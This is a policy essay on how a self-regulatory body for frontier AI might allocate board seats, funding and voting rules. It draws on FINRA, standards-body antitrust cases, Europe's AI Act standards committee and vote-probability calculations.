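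Public governors hold at least half the places on FINRA's nominating committee, which can propose a candidate for each elected seat. Anyone else who wants to stand needs signatures from 3 per cent of the firms in the seat's size class, which in 2026 meant five large firms or 86 small ones. FINRA and its staff may not take sides in a contested election, but the nominating committee may send voters two mailings supporting its candidate.

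In 2026 the committee nominated Scott Curtis, chief operating officer of Raymond James Financial, for a large-firm seat. It left the open small-firm seat to candidates who ran by petition. Curtis won, and FINRA announced that Jay Gettenberg, who runs a small brokerage firm, had taken the small-firm seat.

Curtis has also chaired the board since February 2025, so a board with a public majority chose an industry governor to lead it. The chair presides at meetings and can add items to the agenda, but has few other powers. An industry chair may be acceptable when there are 3,000 firms. On an AI board, an industry chair would work for a company whose models the board regularly discussed, so the chair should be an independent member.

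### FINRA's record

FINRA's critics mostly accuse it of going easy on large firms. Kahn reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly criticised it for favouring the brokerage firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Whistleblowers have accused it of doing little about problem brokers at major firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said that some larger firms found it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine "than devote the resources necessary to meet their compliance obligations".

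Another complaint is about Rule 4111, which lets FINRA label a firm "restricted" and make it set money aside in a special deposit if the firm or its brokers have a serious history of misconduct. BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database, has been able to show the label since June 2023. Nine months later it showed no restricted firms (Rozen, 2024, *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms*). SLCG Economic Consulting found none in the first year and identified at least 13 firms that, by its own analysis, deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it has an interest, but it used public records that others can check.

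FINRA replied that the process was still under way. There is also some evidence that the threat worked before FINRA had labelled anyone. Rozen reported that in 2022 firms began changing whom they hired and dismissing brokers with bad records to stay below the threshold. Under FINRA's *4111. Restricted Firm Obligations*, a firm that meets the criteria for the first time may cut its staff once to escape the label. This protects the firm's customers, but a dismissed broker may find work at another firm. FINRA kept the rule after its slow start, and a firm called Reid & Rudiger requested a hearing under it in February 2026 (FINRA, 2026).

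FINRA's disciplinary actions against firms fell in 2025, and one analysis quoted in InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) called this "a significant reining-in" of enforcement. Even though three seats on FINRA's board are reserved for small firms, executives at those firms still complained that FINRA picks on them because they can't afford to fight back.

FINRA's *A Year of Progress* (2026) describes a different emphasis, with updated rules, more help for firms trying to comply, and more work against fraud and cyberattacks. *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* (Waddell, 2026) reports that an investor advocate and the head of a bond dealers' association both criticised this programme at a House hearing in March. The advocate found its notices "lengthy, unwieldy and ambiguous", while the association head wanted proof that it would produce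 real rule changes. Criticism from both sides could mean that FINRA is balanced, or that it serves neither side well.

FINRA had a public majority throughout these disputes, so a majority was not enough to prevent them. It is hard to say how much the industry governors contributed, and how much was due to public governors with long Wall Street careers or to the firms' fees. Bennett's complaint about fines is the easiest to apply to AI. A few million dollars would matter even less to a frontier developer than to a large brokerage firm, and a delayed release would cost the developer far more. An AI body should therefore rely more on withholding a pass than on fines.

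### One seat per company or elected seats

Thomas gives two reasons for having developers elect their board members jointly. First, an elected member needs support from several companies, so they are less able to push a rule that helps one company at the others' expense. Second, the board stays small. Thomas wants independent members to outnumber industry members by two or three, so a board with a seat for each of twelve companies would need at least 26 people, while a board with four elected industry members could have ten or eleven.

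Giving every company a seat has advantages too. Everyone knows which company each member represents, and a newcomer gets a seat without having to win its competitors' votes. A company that has just lost an election may be slower to hand over an unreleased model.

Elections also protect better against rules that favour one company over its rivals than against weak rules. A member who depends on votes from rival companies has good reason to oppose such favouritism, but equally good reason to support whatever the whole industry wants, including weaker tests. Members with company seats might argue with each other more. The independent majority therefore has to guard against weak rules.

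The voting method matters because a group of large developers could shut out the rest. If twelve companies vote separately on each of four seats, any seven that agree can win all four. If instead each company has a single vote and the four candidates with the most votes win, any three companies that agree on a candidate are sure of a seat. A single vote would work better for frontier AI than FINRA's size classes, which might contain only two or three developers each.

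Thomas accepts that it may be politically necessary to give each founding company its own seat at first. He would have the law require a switch to elections once membership passed a set number. This is sensible, but membership might never get that high if few companies can afford to build frontier models. The founders would also have a reason to keep others out. Thomas reduces that risk by letting the supervisor decide who qualifies as a member. The law could reduce it further by requiring elections after two years even if membership was still below the set number.

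### Three cases of abuse

Companies have misused standards bodies in ways that limiting their seats would not have prevented. The misuse that led to *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) took only two people. The society, known as ASME, publishes a safety code for boilers, which most US states had written into law. It required a device to cut off a boiler's fuel when the water fell too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In 1971 a smaller company, Hydrolevel, won an important customer from it with a device that included a time delay.

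John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay was acceptable. James and Hardin both worked on the wording. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who also drafted the reply. He suggested in his reply that a time delay could be dangerous, and ASME sent the reply on its letterhead without a vote by the subcommittee. McDonnell & Miller then used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device.

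Hydrolevel sued and eventually went out of business. The Supreme Court held ASME liable, even though it had not approved the scheme or gained from it, because the two men had acted with the authority that ASME appeared to give them. The Court expected liability to make standards bodies watch their volunteers more closely.

An AI body will receive many similar questions, such as whether a new way of monitoring a model satisfies a rule written for an older one. Only staff with no ties to a developer should answer them. These staff should name the company that asked, invite comments from any company whose product the answer would affect, and publish their answer.

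*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a vote on changing an electrical code that the National Fire Protection Association publishes and many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 a maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, proposed allowing plastic as well as steel conduit in more buildings. An expert panel approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority of the members at the association's annual meeting.

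Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association, attend the meeting and vote no. Allied Tube, the largest producer of steel conduit, brought 155 of them, including employees who did not work on electrical products and a sales director's wife. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel companies had got round its rules without breaking them.

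Allied Tube argued that it had only been trying to influence governments, which antitrust law generally permits. The Supreme Court disagreed because a private association whose members have money at stake is not a legislature. A frontier developer couldn't recruit 155 voters to a body with twelve members, but it might register a subsidiary or a start-up it controls as a separate member. The body should count a company and everything it controls as one voter, and close the list of voters before it publishes a proposal. A rule based on control would miss minority stakes such as Google's in Anthropic, so companies should also disclose those.

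In 2007 ISO and its sister organisation for electrical standards held a fast-track vote on Office Open XML, the format behind Microsoft Office files. Countries had five months to examine a specification of about 6,000 pages. ISO had already approved a rival format, OpenDocument, with support from IBM and Sun Microsystems. The dispute over Microsoft's format took place in dozens of countries.

Each country's standards organisation decided its own vote, so companies lobbied the organisations one by one. In Sweden, more than twenty companies, most of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee shortly before its vote and helped produce a large majority in favour. Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing support for taking part, which it said broke its policy. The Swedish organisation cancelled the result, officially because one participant had voted more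 than once. IBM also campaigned hard to influence the committees, on the opposing side.

The format failed in September 2007, when only 53 per cent of the countries participating actively in the work voted yes and it needed two-thirds. In February 2008 delegates in Geneva had five days to deal with about a thousand proposed changes, and they settled most of them in a single vote without discussion. Enough countries then changed sides to raise support to 75 per cent. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but the leaders of the two organisations rejected their appeals.

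Supporters could reasonably answer that the process had corrected many faults in the format and that a public standard was better than a private one, but the timetable is harder to defend. Frontier developers will probably offer their own tests and safety frameworks to an AI body as ready-made drafts, and some may be the best available. But the body should not fast-track any company's method into a standard. The board should vote only after its staff have answered every serious technical objection in writing, and any board member the company employs should abstain.

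As another safeguard, Mueller and Yoo propose requiring consensus within each group of participants instead of across all of them. If civil society made up 15 per cent of a committee, the other 85 per cent could then no longer claim consensus over its objections. The rule would also let industry block a stricter test, so it suits an advisory committee better than a board.

### When antitrust law requires government supervision

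Federal antitrust law does not apply to a state government's own decisions. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court considered whether a board run by members of a profession shares that exemption. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists, elected by other dentists. After dentists complained about cheaper competitors, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth.

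The Court ruled that when a controlling number of a state board's decision-makers are active in a market, the board is exempt only if the state actively supervises it. The state must also have clearly chosen to limit competition. The supervisor may not be active in the same market and must be able to veto or change the board's decisions. It must also review the substance of those decisions, because an unused power to intervene is not enough.

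The ruling would apply directly if a state created a frontier AI board and gave developers control of it. A federal SRO's antitrust treatment would depend on the law that created it, although Congress would have good reason to require the same kind of review. Thomas notes that the constitutional limits on giving public power to private groups already prevent an SRO's rules from taking effect without government approval. A purely private body has no exemption from antitrust law. An independent majority doesn't change that, but it makes it harder to show that competitors used the board to reach an agreement among themselves.

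Under a 2004 law, anyone who sues a standards body over its standards can recover only actual damages, rather than triple damages, if the body has notified the government and follows open procedures, with a balance of interests and a right of appeal. This protection does not cover the companies taking part. A board dominated by a few developers might have trouble showing that it balances interests, so distributing seats fairly has some legal value.

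AI companies want more protection than this, and have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can agree to slow development, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The headline gives the administration's view that the companies want to keep competitors out. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson had already questioned their sincerity in Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, and Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The companies do face legal risk, however. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers.

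Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge their plans. That expert also warned that industries have often set "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another doubted that safety benefits can legally excuse harm to competition, and cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that competitive bidding would make buildings less safe.

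In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. He suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, which allows approved agreements between companies for national defence, to protect an early version of the SRO until Congress passes the exemption that Thomas wants.

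Companies that write tests together face very different antitrust risks from companies that agree to delay products. A body with independent control, published procedures and a favourable business review letter could probably let companies write tests together without an antitrust exemption. An agreement to delay products needs a government decision, whoever sits on the board.

### Who pays

A company that pays for a large part of the budget can have more influence than its seats give it, because it can threaten to stop paying. Nguyen and colleagues compared industry funding to the credit-rating business, where an agency that gave a paying customer a strict rating could lose the next job to a competitor. The commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

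The comparison with rating agencies only partly fits a self-regulatory organization with compulsory membership, because a brokerage firm can't switch to a more lenient regulator. FINRA sets its own fees, and after 15 days' notice it can suspend a firm that doesn't pay. A voluntary AI body would be closer to a rating agency, since a developer that disliked its tests could leave or pay someone else to do them.

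Compulsory fees still leave some concerns. In December 2025 FINRA's board approved a $100 million rebate of that year's fees to member firms, about a thirteenth of its annual budget (FINRA, 2026). FINRA explained that it had done well financially and is a non-profit. That is a fair reason to return money, but people who think its enforcement is weak would presumably have preferred to spend it on investigators. An AI body should keep any surplus for future testing, since costs could rise sharply with a new generation of models.

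Thomas would collect the money from compute providers, the companies that rent out the computing power AI needs, so no single developer could threaten the budget. The providers would pass the cost on to all their customers, including people running foreign and open-weight models on American machines. A levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $100 million from every $100 billion spent on computing.

The largest compute providers include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which develop models themselves or own parts of companies that do, so the levy would spread the cost more widely but frontier companies would still pay. Hospitals and universities would also help pay to test models they had no part in building. The main advantage is that the law would set the rate, so a provider could not reduce its payment after an unwelcome decision.

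Nguyen and colleagues would go further and let only non-industry money pay for the specifications. A strict reading would rule out Thomas's levy, because much of the money would come from AI companies. The alternatives also have weaknesses, since Congress can cut a public grant for political reasons and foundations have their own views on regulation.

Whether funders can withhold their money may matter more than who they are. The US accounting standards board, FASB, once relied partly on voluntary contributions. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress replaced those contributions in 2002 with a compulsory fee on listed companies. Companies that follow FASB's rules still fund it, but they can't punish it by stopping their donations. A frontier AI body could pay for specifications from a fixed share of a compulsory levy, held in a separate fund that industry members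 don't control. If no law imposes a levy, the founding companies could pay several years' costs in advance and give up any right to take the money back.

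## Deciding on seats for governments, civil society and the public

Independent experts, an open-source member and industry members would give a board plenty of knowledge, but none of them would answer to the public. The independence screen covers only ties to developers, so someone could pass it with no interest in consumers, workers or privacy. Few of FINRA's public governors, for example, were known mainly as advocates for investors.

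This gap could affect what the body measures. Hassabis's plan names cybersecurity, biological threats and deception. A model could pass tests for all of these and still repeat people's medical details from its training data, or rank job applicants lower because of their names. Testers can look for both problems before release if somebody adds them to the list of tests. Effects on jobs are harder to test for, because a 30-day review cannot show how many translators will lose work over the next five years. A trade unionist on the board might do better to ask for regular data on how employers use the models than for a pass mark.

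### The case for public seats

Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest organisations, and protect funding for assessments of privacy and other rights. Their reasoning is partly commercial. American models compete abroad with cheaper ones, and a certificate will help to sell them only if foreign customers trust the body that issues it. This forecast is plausible, but a foreign regulator might care more about seeing the test results than about having a vote. The protected funding may matter more than the seats, because a privacy advocate on a board with no money for privacy tests could raise objections but do little else.

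Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues from democracy instead of trade. He or she objects that a few executives and officials are settling the rules in private meetings, and wants any governance structure to be representative, transparent and accountable. The article cites one poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development, and another in which 57 per cent favoured immediate federal regulation. The polls show that people want outside control of the companies, but give little guidance on who should sit on a board.

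Austin is as critical of the government as of the companies. President Trump had threatened frontier developers with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down. In late September the developers' leaders signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to regulate themselves. The next morning the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who had attended the signing, revealed an investigation into several of the signatories. If Austin is right that officials have put their own wish for speed above what the public wants, a government seat on the board would not represent the public.

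### Seats for governments

If an American official had a vote, other members might hesitate to oppose someone whose employer can investigate a developer or block its exports. If the government supervises the body, it can already overrule the board and doesn't need a vote. Without a supervisor, the founders may be tempted to offer an official a seat as a substitute, but the other members could outvote that official and the board would still appear to have government approval. A non-voting liaison, whose written advice the body publishes, would give the board the government's knowledge and put less pressure on its members.

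Security agencies need a separate channel. Nguyen and colleagues proposed that a small group with security clearances pass intelligence about threats to testers, who could use it to improve their tests without letting the government write them. They also warned that a body with early access to every developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

Board members should stay out of testing, which weakens the common objection that members of the public can't be trusted with secret information. Secrecy is still a problem when the board sets the acceptable level of risk, because the best evidence of a threat may be classified. Two or three members could obtain security clearances, read the evidence and tell the others how far it supports the staff's advice. At least one of them should come from outside industry and the security agencies.

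With allied governments, the problem is how many countries to include. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups that could write frontier standards together. The first is the eleven original signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI safety, including the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and South Korea. The paper rates this group high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy. A worldwide group gets the opposite ratings. A group of the United States and China, perhaps joined by the other signatories, rates high on expertise and medium on speed and legitimacy.

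These ratings are the paper's own untested judgements, but they suggest that a few allied seats would improve the body's standing much more in London or Tokyo than in Brasília or Nairobi.

Allied governments' testing institutes could begin as observers. Britain's AI Security Institute has already found vulnerabilities in American models, so it would bring expertise as well as represent its government. Giving a foreign government a vote would make more sense if it agreed to accept the body's results in its own market, though Congress might object to any foreign vote on rules for American companies.

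### Who takes part in Europe's AI standards

Europe has more experience of public-interest groups in AI standard-setting. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021. It writes the standards that support the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Once the European Commission approves a standard and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. JTC 21 is a large drafting committee rather than a board, but it shows what happens when outsiders try to take part.

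CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members. For its report *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added others from colleagues' posts and conference profiles. Of the 143 people it identified, 55 per cent represented companies (54 people) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13, or 9 per cent, came from civil society.

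The sample covers much of the committee but not all of it. The Commission put the total at more than 200 experts at the time, while ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives more than 300. The sample may also be biased, because a consultant looking for clients has more reason to mention the work online than a civil servant does, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect such bias.

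The European Commission gave a different account in February 2026, when it replied to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a questionnaire, launched in March 2025 by JTC 21's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform closed to the public, so outsiders can't check how many people answered or who counted as independent.

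Both counts could be roughly right. If every consultant in the campaigners' sample had ticked "independent", only the 54 company representatives would have counted as industry, leaving the other 62 per cent outside it. Consultants do not have to declare their clients publicly. A frontier AI body should publish each participant's employer and main clients to avoid the same dispute.

Headcounts are also a poor guide to voting power. National standards organisations vote on JTC 21's drafts, and a multinational can join the national committee in every country where it has an office. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions "all have the same line manager". In the British committee, two of 89 members came from civil society. EU law guarantees a place in the process to groups representing consumers, workers, environmental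 interests and small businesses, but these groups cannot vote.

### What it costs to take part

Most experts at JTC 21 pay for their own travel and hotels. A representative of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) described collecting its members' views and attending meetings as a full-time job. Another non-profit expert needed nine months to get access to the documents, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

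The consumer group ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year in EU grants, the environmental coalition ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000. Small Business Standards has received €1.65 million for particular projects. The grants fund work on standards of every kind, from toys to batteries. The European Commission says they offset most of the groups' costs, but concedes that long procedures and a lack of specialist skills still hold the groups back.

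The money does seem to give these groups a real presence. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management standards, ANEC has experts in every working group, and ETUC has led the inclusiveness group from the start. ECOS mostly just follows the AI work, perhaps because it has more pressing subjects. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen had about 200 participants, including these consumer, union and small-business groups as well as children's-rights and equality organisations.

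It is harder to show that this presence changed the standards. The clearest dispute concerned ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A Microsoft employee had edited it, and large American companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt it. But the standard defines risk mainly as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act is about risk to people's health, safety and rights. An expert who served on both committees said nobody had challenged this definition internationally until it came up in JTC 21. The European Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for the Act's quality-management requirement.

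Civil-society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a difference in the working groups. In this dispute, though, the decisive advantage was a public authority's power to refuse to recognise the result. The dispute also took up more than a year, which complicates the claim that public participation is what slows standards down.

### The European work in 2026

In October 2026 the EU published the reference to the committee's first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, in its Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Earlier that month the Commission had proposed cutting the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four and making it easier for smaller firms to take part (The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation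 pressures* (2026)). Developers would still release several generations of frontier models in four years.

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) cites the code of conduct at CEN and CENELEC as a source of transparency. But the same code forbids participants from naming one another without consent when they pass on what they heard outside the official minutes.

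Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the European Commission to apply its rules for expert groups, which include publishing members' affiliations and declarations of interest. The Commission replied that its conflict-of-interest rules would exclude companies that supply AI systems, and with them much of the expertise. That is a fair objection to banning members with conflicts of interest, but a weak reason not to require disclosure.

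The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), published on 25 November, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards and is working to involve more of civil society. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards organisations to be more transparent.

### Knowledge and standing

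For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study from Oxford, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write or use AI standards, or work for rival organisations. Their test case was fairness in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Interviewees said civil society, smaller companies and the Global South were under-represented. One contrasted well-paid specialists from large technology companies, who spend 80 hours a week on standards, with civil-society experts who struggle to find five. By one estimate in the study, a new member of a standards committee may need more than 18 months to feel comfortable there.

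According to the study, a standards body needs both international acceptance and current knowledge of frontier models, but seldom finds them in one place. International organisations such as ISO have a strong reputation with governments and procedures that many countries accept, while companies, government testing institutes and engineering consortia hold much of the current knowledge. Some interviewees noted that OpenAI and several other advanced developers were largely absent from formal standard-setting. ISO standards also take 18 to 36 months, so the study proposes that ISO write broad rules for well-understood problems and leave detailed test methods to faster organisations.

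Many interviewees doubted that technical committees could handle fairness. Legal systems define it differently, and more engineering knowledge would not settle which definition is right. American practice treats a group's selection rate as a possible sign of discrimination if it is below four-fifths of the most favoured group's. One interviewee said that a system built to that rule would be illegal in the UK.

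Some interviewees also reported that wider participation had slowed the work. People who could attend only occasionally reopened points the committee had almost agreed on, and newcomers misunderstood the procedure. Because the interviewees were chosen for variety, the study cannot show how common these problems are. But the explanation is convincing, and it suggests that a few paid, trained public members who attend every meeting should cause less delay than many volunteers who attend occasionally.

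It also helps to involve civil society and public representatives in the decisions they can contribute to. A consumer advocate will add little to a discussion of how to measure a model's ability to design a toxin, and may well slow it down. But the same person can ask who would bear the risk if the measurement were wrong, which the board should consider when it decides how much risk to accept.

### An open committee in the United States

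A standards body can open participation instead of reserving seats. In June 2026 the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), a standards developer accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), invited people to help write a framework for managing the distinctive risks of frontier AI. Any party that the standard would materially affect can take part. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) addresses the invitation to industry, government, academia and civil society.

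This is simpler than the European route, where most experts must first join a national committee. It also prevents officials from excluding a critic by leaving a seat empty. But the announcement offers no money for taking part, and the European record suggests that without funding, the participants will mostly be those who can afford to come. The director of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, helped to promote the project and was to chair a session about it in July. The speakers were to come from Microsoft, the government's standards institute and the University of California, Berkeley, with no one from a consumer group or a union.

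That is only one conference session, and it is too early to judge the committee. The format suits a voluntary framework, which companies can ignore if it turns out badly. A board that can stop a release needs a fixed membership, because otherwise a company could fill the room with supporters before an important vote, as the steel producers did in 1980.

### When something less than a vote is enough

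A public-interest group can influence a board without joining it. The arrangements below can also be combined.

| Arrangement | Enough when | Too weak when |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to consult and reply in writing | The question is mainly technical and a supervisor or court can check the reply | Nobody can make the board think again |
| Observer with papers and a right to speak | The observer needs early warning and can act elsewhere, as an allied government can | The board makes its real decisions in closed sessions |
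| Paid consumer advocate | The question is complicated and the companies can afford far more analysis | The board controls the advocate's budget |
| Citizen panel | The board must decide how much risk to accept or which harms matter most | Decisions come every few weeks, or the board can ignore the answer |

Consultation is the cheapest of these options and the easiest to turn into a formality. The US standards institute NIST and Britain's AI Standards Hub have run pilots that collect comments on early drafts from a wider range of people and pass them to the committees. Some civil-society interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that anything short of full participation would give them no real influence. That may be too pessimistic where a supervisor can send back a rule because the board ignored a serious objection. A consultative group can also have some control over its own agenda. For example,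 the EU's advisory forum elected one co-chair from its commercial members and one from its non-commercial members in November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

A paid advocate deals better with the gap between 80 hours and five. Many American states employ one to argue for households when electricity companies want to raise prices. For frontier AI, the advocate would need a few technical staff, access to the body's non-secret evidence and the right to appeal against a rule. Its funding should be a fixed share of the body's income, so that a board that disliked the advocate's work could not cut it.

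Citizen panels suit questions about values. In 2002 the British body that decides which treatments the health service should fund set up a council of 30 members of the public. The council considered questions such as whether a patient's age should affect priority for treatment, and left the clinical evidence to specialists. A frontier AI body could ask a similar panel each year how to weigh a small chance of a serious attack against the benefits of a more capable model. The board should have to publicly explain any decision to depart from the panel's answer.

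Public institutions could also make the value judgements themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, suggested that the European Commission write its own specifications for safety and rights where technical standards fall short, and that a public benchmarking institute take up the questions JTC 21 avoids. If a supervisor handled these judgements well, an AI standards body could manage with observers and an advocate.

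The case for giving a public-interest member a vote is strongest when no supervisor oversees the board, because the board's list of dangers and its limit on acceptable risk are then final. At least one such member should vote on both. That member should pass the same independence screen as the experts, including the check on donors. One member cannot speak for everyone, since a patients' group may want a medical model on the market quickly while a nurses' union wants to delay it. The body should therefore also fund an advocate's office that must publish the opposing views before the board votes.

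## Setting the numbers: majorities, vetoes and blocs

A board with more independent than industry members can still do what industry wants, because the outcome also depends on who attends, how many votes a decision needs and which members vote together. The board's designers should settle the seat numbers and voting rules together.

### The balance rules in use

FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires public governors to outnumber industry governors, but not to be a majority of the board. The board currently has 12 public governors, 10 industry governors and a chief executive, for a total of 23 members. The public governors can win a vote of the full board by themselves only if all 12 agree. For three years after FINRA's creation in 2007, they could not win one by themselves even if they all agreed, because the board had 11 public governors, two chief executives and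 the same 10 industry seats, listed in the Federal Register (2008).

The chief executive's vote matters when the margin is this small. FINRA's by-laws count the chief executive as a governor, though neither a public nor an industry one, and do not bar the chief executive from voting. Under FINRA's *Qualifications*, by contrast, the chief executive sits on the board of FINRA's regulatory subsidiary without a vote. The by-laws could have included the same restriction, so the chief executive presumably does vote on the main board. Thomas wants independents to outnumber industry by two or three, but does not say whether an AI body's chief executive would vote.

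The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2025), which accredits standards developers, says no interest category should normally have more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards, or a majority on any other committee. Developers can ask ANSI to approve a different balance. They must at least consider separate categories for producers, users and people with a general interest, and they may not invent categories to get round the limit.

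ANSI's example of a voting rule also requires at least two-thirds of those voting to approve a standard. On a safety committee of 15, producers could have five seats. If all five vote no and everyone else votes yes, the standard passes with exactly two-thirds. But if one of the others abstains, it gets nine votes out of 14, or 64 per cent, and fails, so a single abstention gives the producers a veto. Absences are less of a problem, because ANSI requires standards developers to let absent members vote before or after a meeting.

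The electricity industry has a similar rule. eCFR's *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization* (2006) require "balanced decisionmaking" in the committees of the grid's SRO. Under NERC's more specific rules of procedure, no two interest categories may dominate the standards process, and no single category may defeat a proposal. NERC's ten voting segments make these limits easy to meet, because any two together have about 20 per cent of the vote, too little to pass a proposal, and one alone has about 10 per cent, too little to block one.

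Both rules suit committees whose members all have something at stake. If a frontier AI body treated its independents as another interest category, they could not hold a majority under ANSI's limit. The body should apply the limit to industry instead. FINRA's board would then fail ANSI's test for safety standards, because industry has 43 per cent of the seats. A board with four industry members and six or seven independents would fit Thomas's margin but would also fail the test.

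### Ten industry votes and a few independents

A calculation shows how much protection an extra independent seat gives. Suppose ten industry members always vote together for a weak rule. Each independent member has a 0.1 probability of joining them and decides separately from the others. The rule passes if more than half of the whole board votes for it.

With 11 independents, the board has 21 members and a majority is 11, so industry needs one independent to join it. The chance that none joins is 0.9¹¹, or 31 per cent, so industry wins 69 per cent of the time. With 12 independents, the board has 22 members and a majority is 12, so industry needs two. The chance that none joins is 0.9¹², or 28 per cent, and the chance that exactly one joins is 12 × 0.1 × 0.9¹¹, or 38 per cent. Industry wins the remaining 34 per cent of the time.

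The last column of the table shows the opposite case, in which all ten industry members oppose a strict rule and each independent supports it with probability 0.9.

| Independents | Total seats | Votes needed | Independents that industry must win over | Chance that a weak rule passes | Chance that a strict rule passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 21 | 11 | 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 12 | 22 | 12 | 2 | 34% | 28% |
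| 13 | 23 | 12 | 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 14 | 24 | 13 | 3 | 16% | 58% |

Adding a thirteenth independent makes a weak rule slightly more likely to pass. The board grows from 22 members to 23, but a majority is still 12, so industry still needs two independent votes and now has 13 independents to seek them from. Adding a fourteenth raises the majority to 13, so industry needs a third independent vote.

A thirteenth independent makes a strict rule much easier to pass, though, because the rule can then pass with one independent opposed, while a board with only 12 needs all of their votes. Thomas's two margins therefore have quite different effects, at least on a board this size. A margin of three gives slightly less protection against weak rules but more than doubles the chance of passing a strict one.

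Nobody has measured how often the independent members of such a board would side with industry, so 0.1 is only an illustration. The effect of odd and even totals doesn't depend on that value.

### When independents do not vote separately

Independent members read the same staff papers and hear the same presentations from developers, so they will often make the same mistakes. Suppose that on one vote in five, industry has an argument that persuades each independent with a probability of 0.5, and that on the other four it persuades nobody. Each independent still joins industry a tenth of the time on average. But industry now wins about 20 per cent of votes whether the board has 11, 12, 13 or 14 independents, because when it has such an argument, it nearly always persuades the two or three independents it needs.

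Adding seats does almost nothing about this. Requiring a majority of the independents as well as a majority of the board would help more. With 12 independents and ten industry members, a weak rule would then need the support of seven independents. If the independents vote separately, the rule's chance of passing falls from 34 per cent to about one in 20,000. If they are open to the same argument, it falls from 20 per cent to 8. The requirement would not make it harder to pass a strict rule that industry opposes, because such a rule already needs the votes of nearly all the independents.

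One of the 12 independents could also undo a careful seat count by always voting with industry. Industry would then need only one of the other 11, and its chance of a majority would rise from 34 to 69 per cent. If a voting chief executive joined them too, industry would have a majority, with 12 of 23 votes.

FINRA's twelve public governors include two former directors of the same SEC division and former senior executives of Morgan Stanley and Piper Sandler. Stoltmann and Edwards criticised this kind of industry background. The governors' careers don't show how they vote, and their knowledge of the industry is useful. But people with similar careers are more likely to find the same argument convincing, so the public governors may hold fewer than twelve separate opinions.

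### Blocs and voting power

When groups vote as blocs, a group's share of the seats can be a poor guide to its influence. The Banzhaf index measures how often a bloc can change the result. John Banzhaf, the lawyer it is named after, showed in the 1960s that some members of a county board in New York State could never affect the outcome of a vote.

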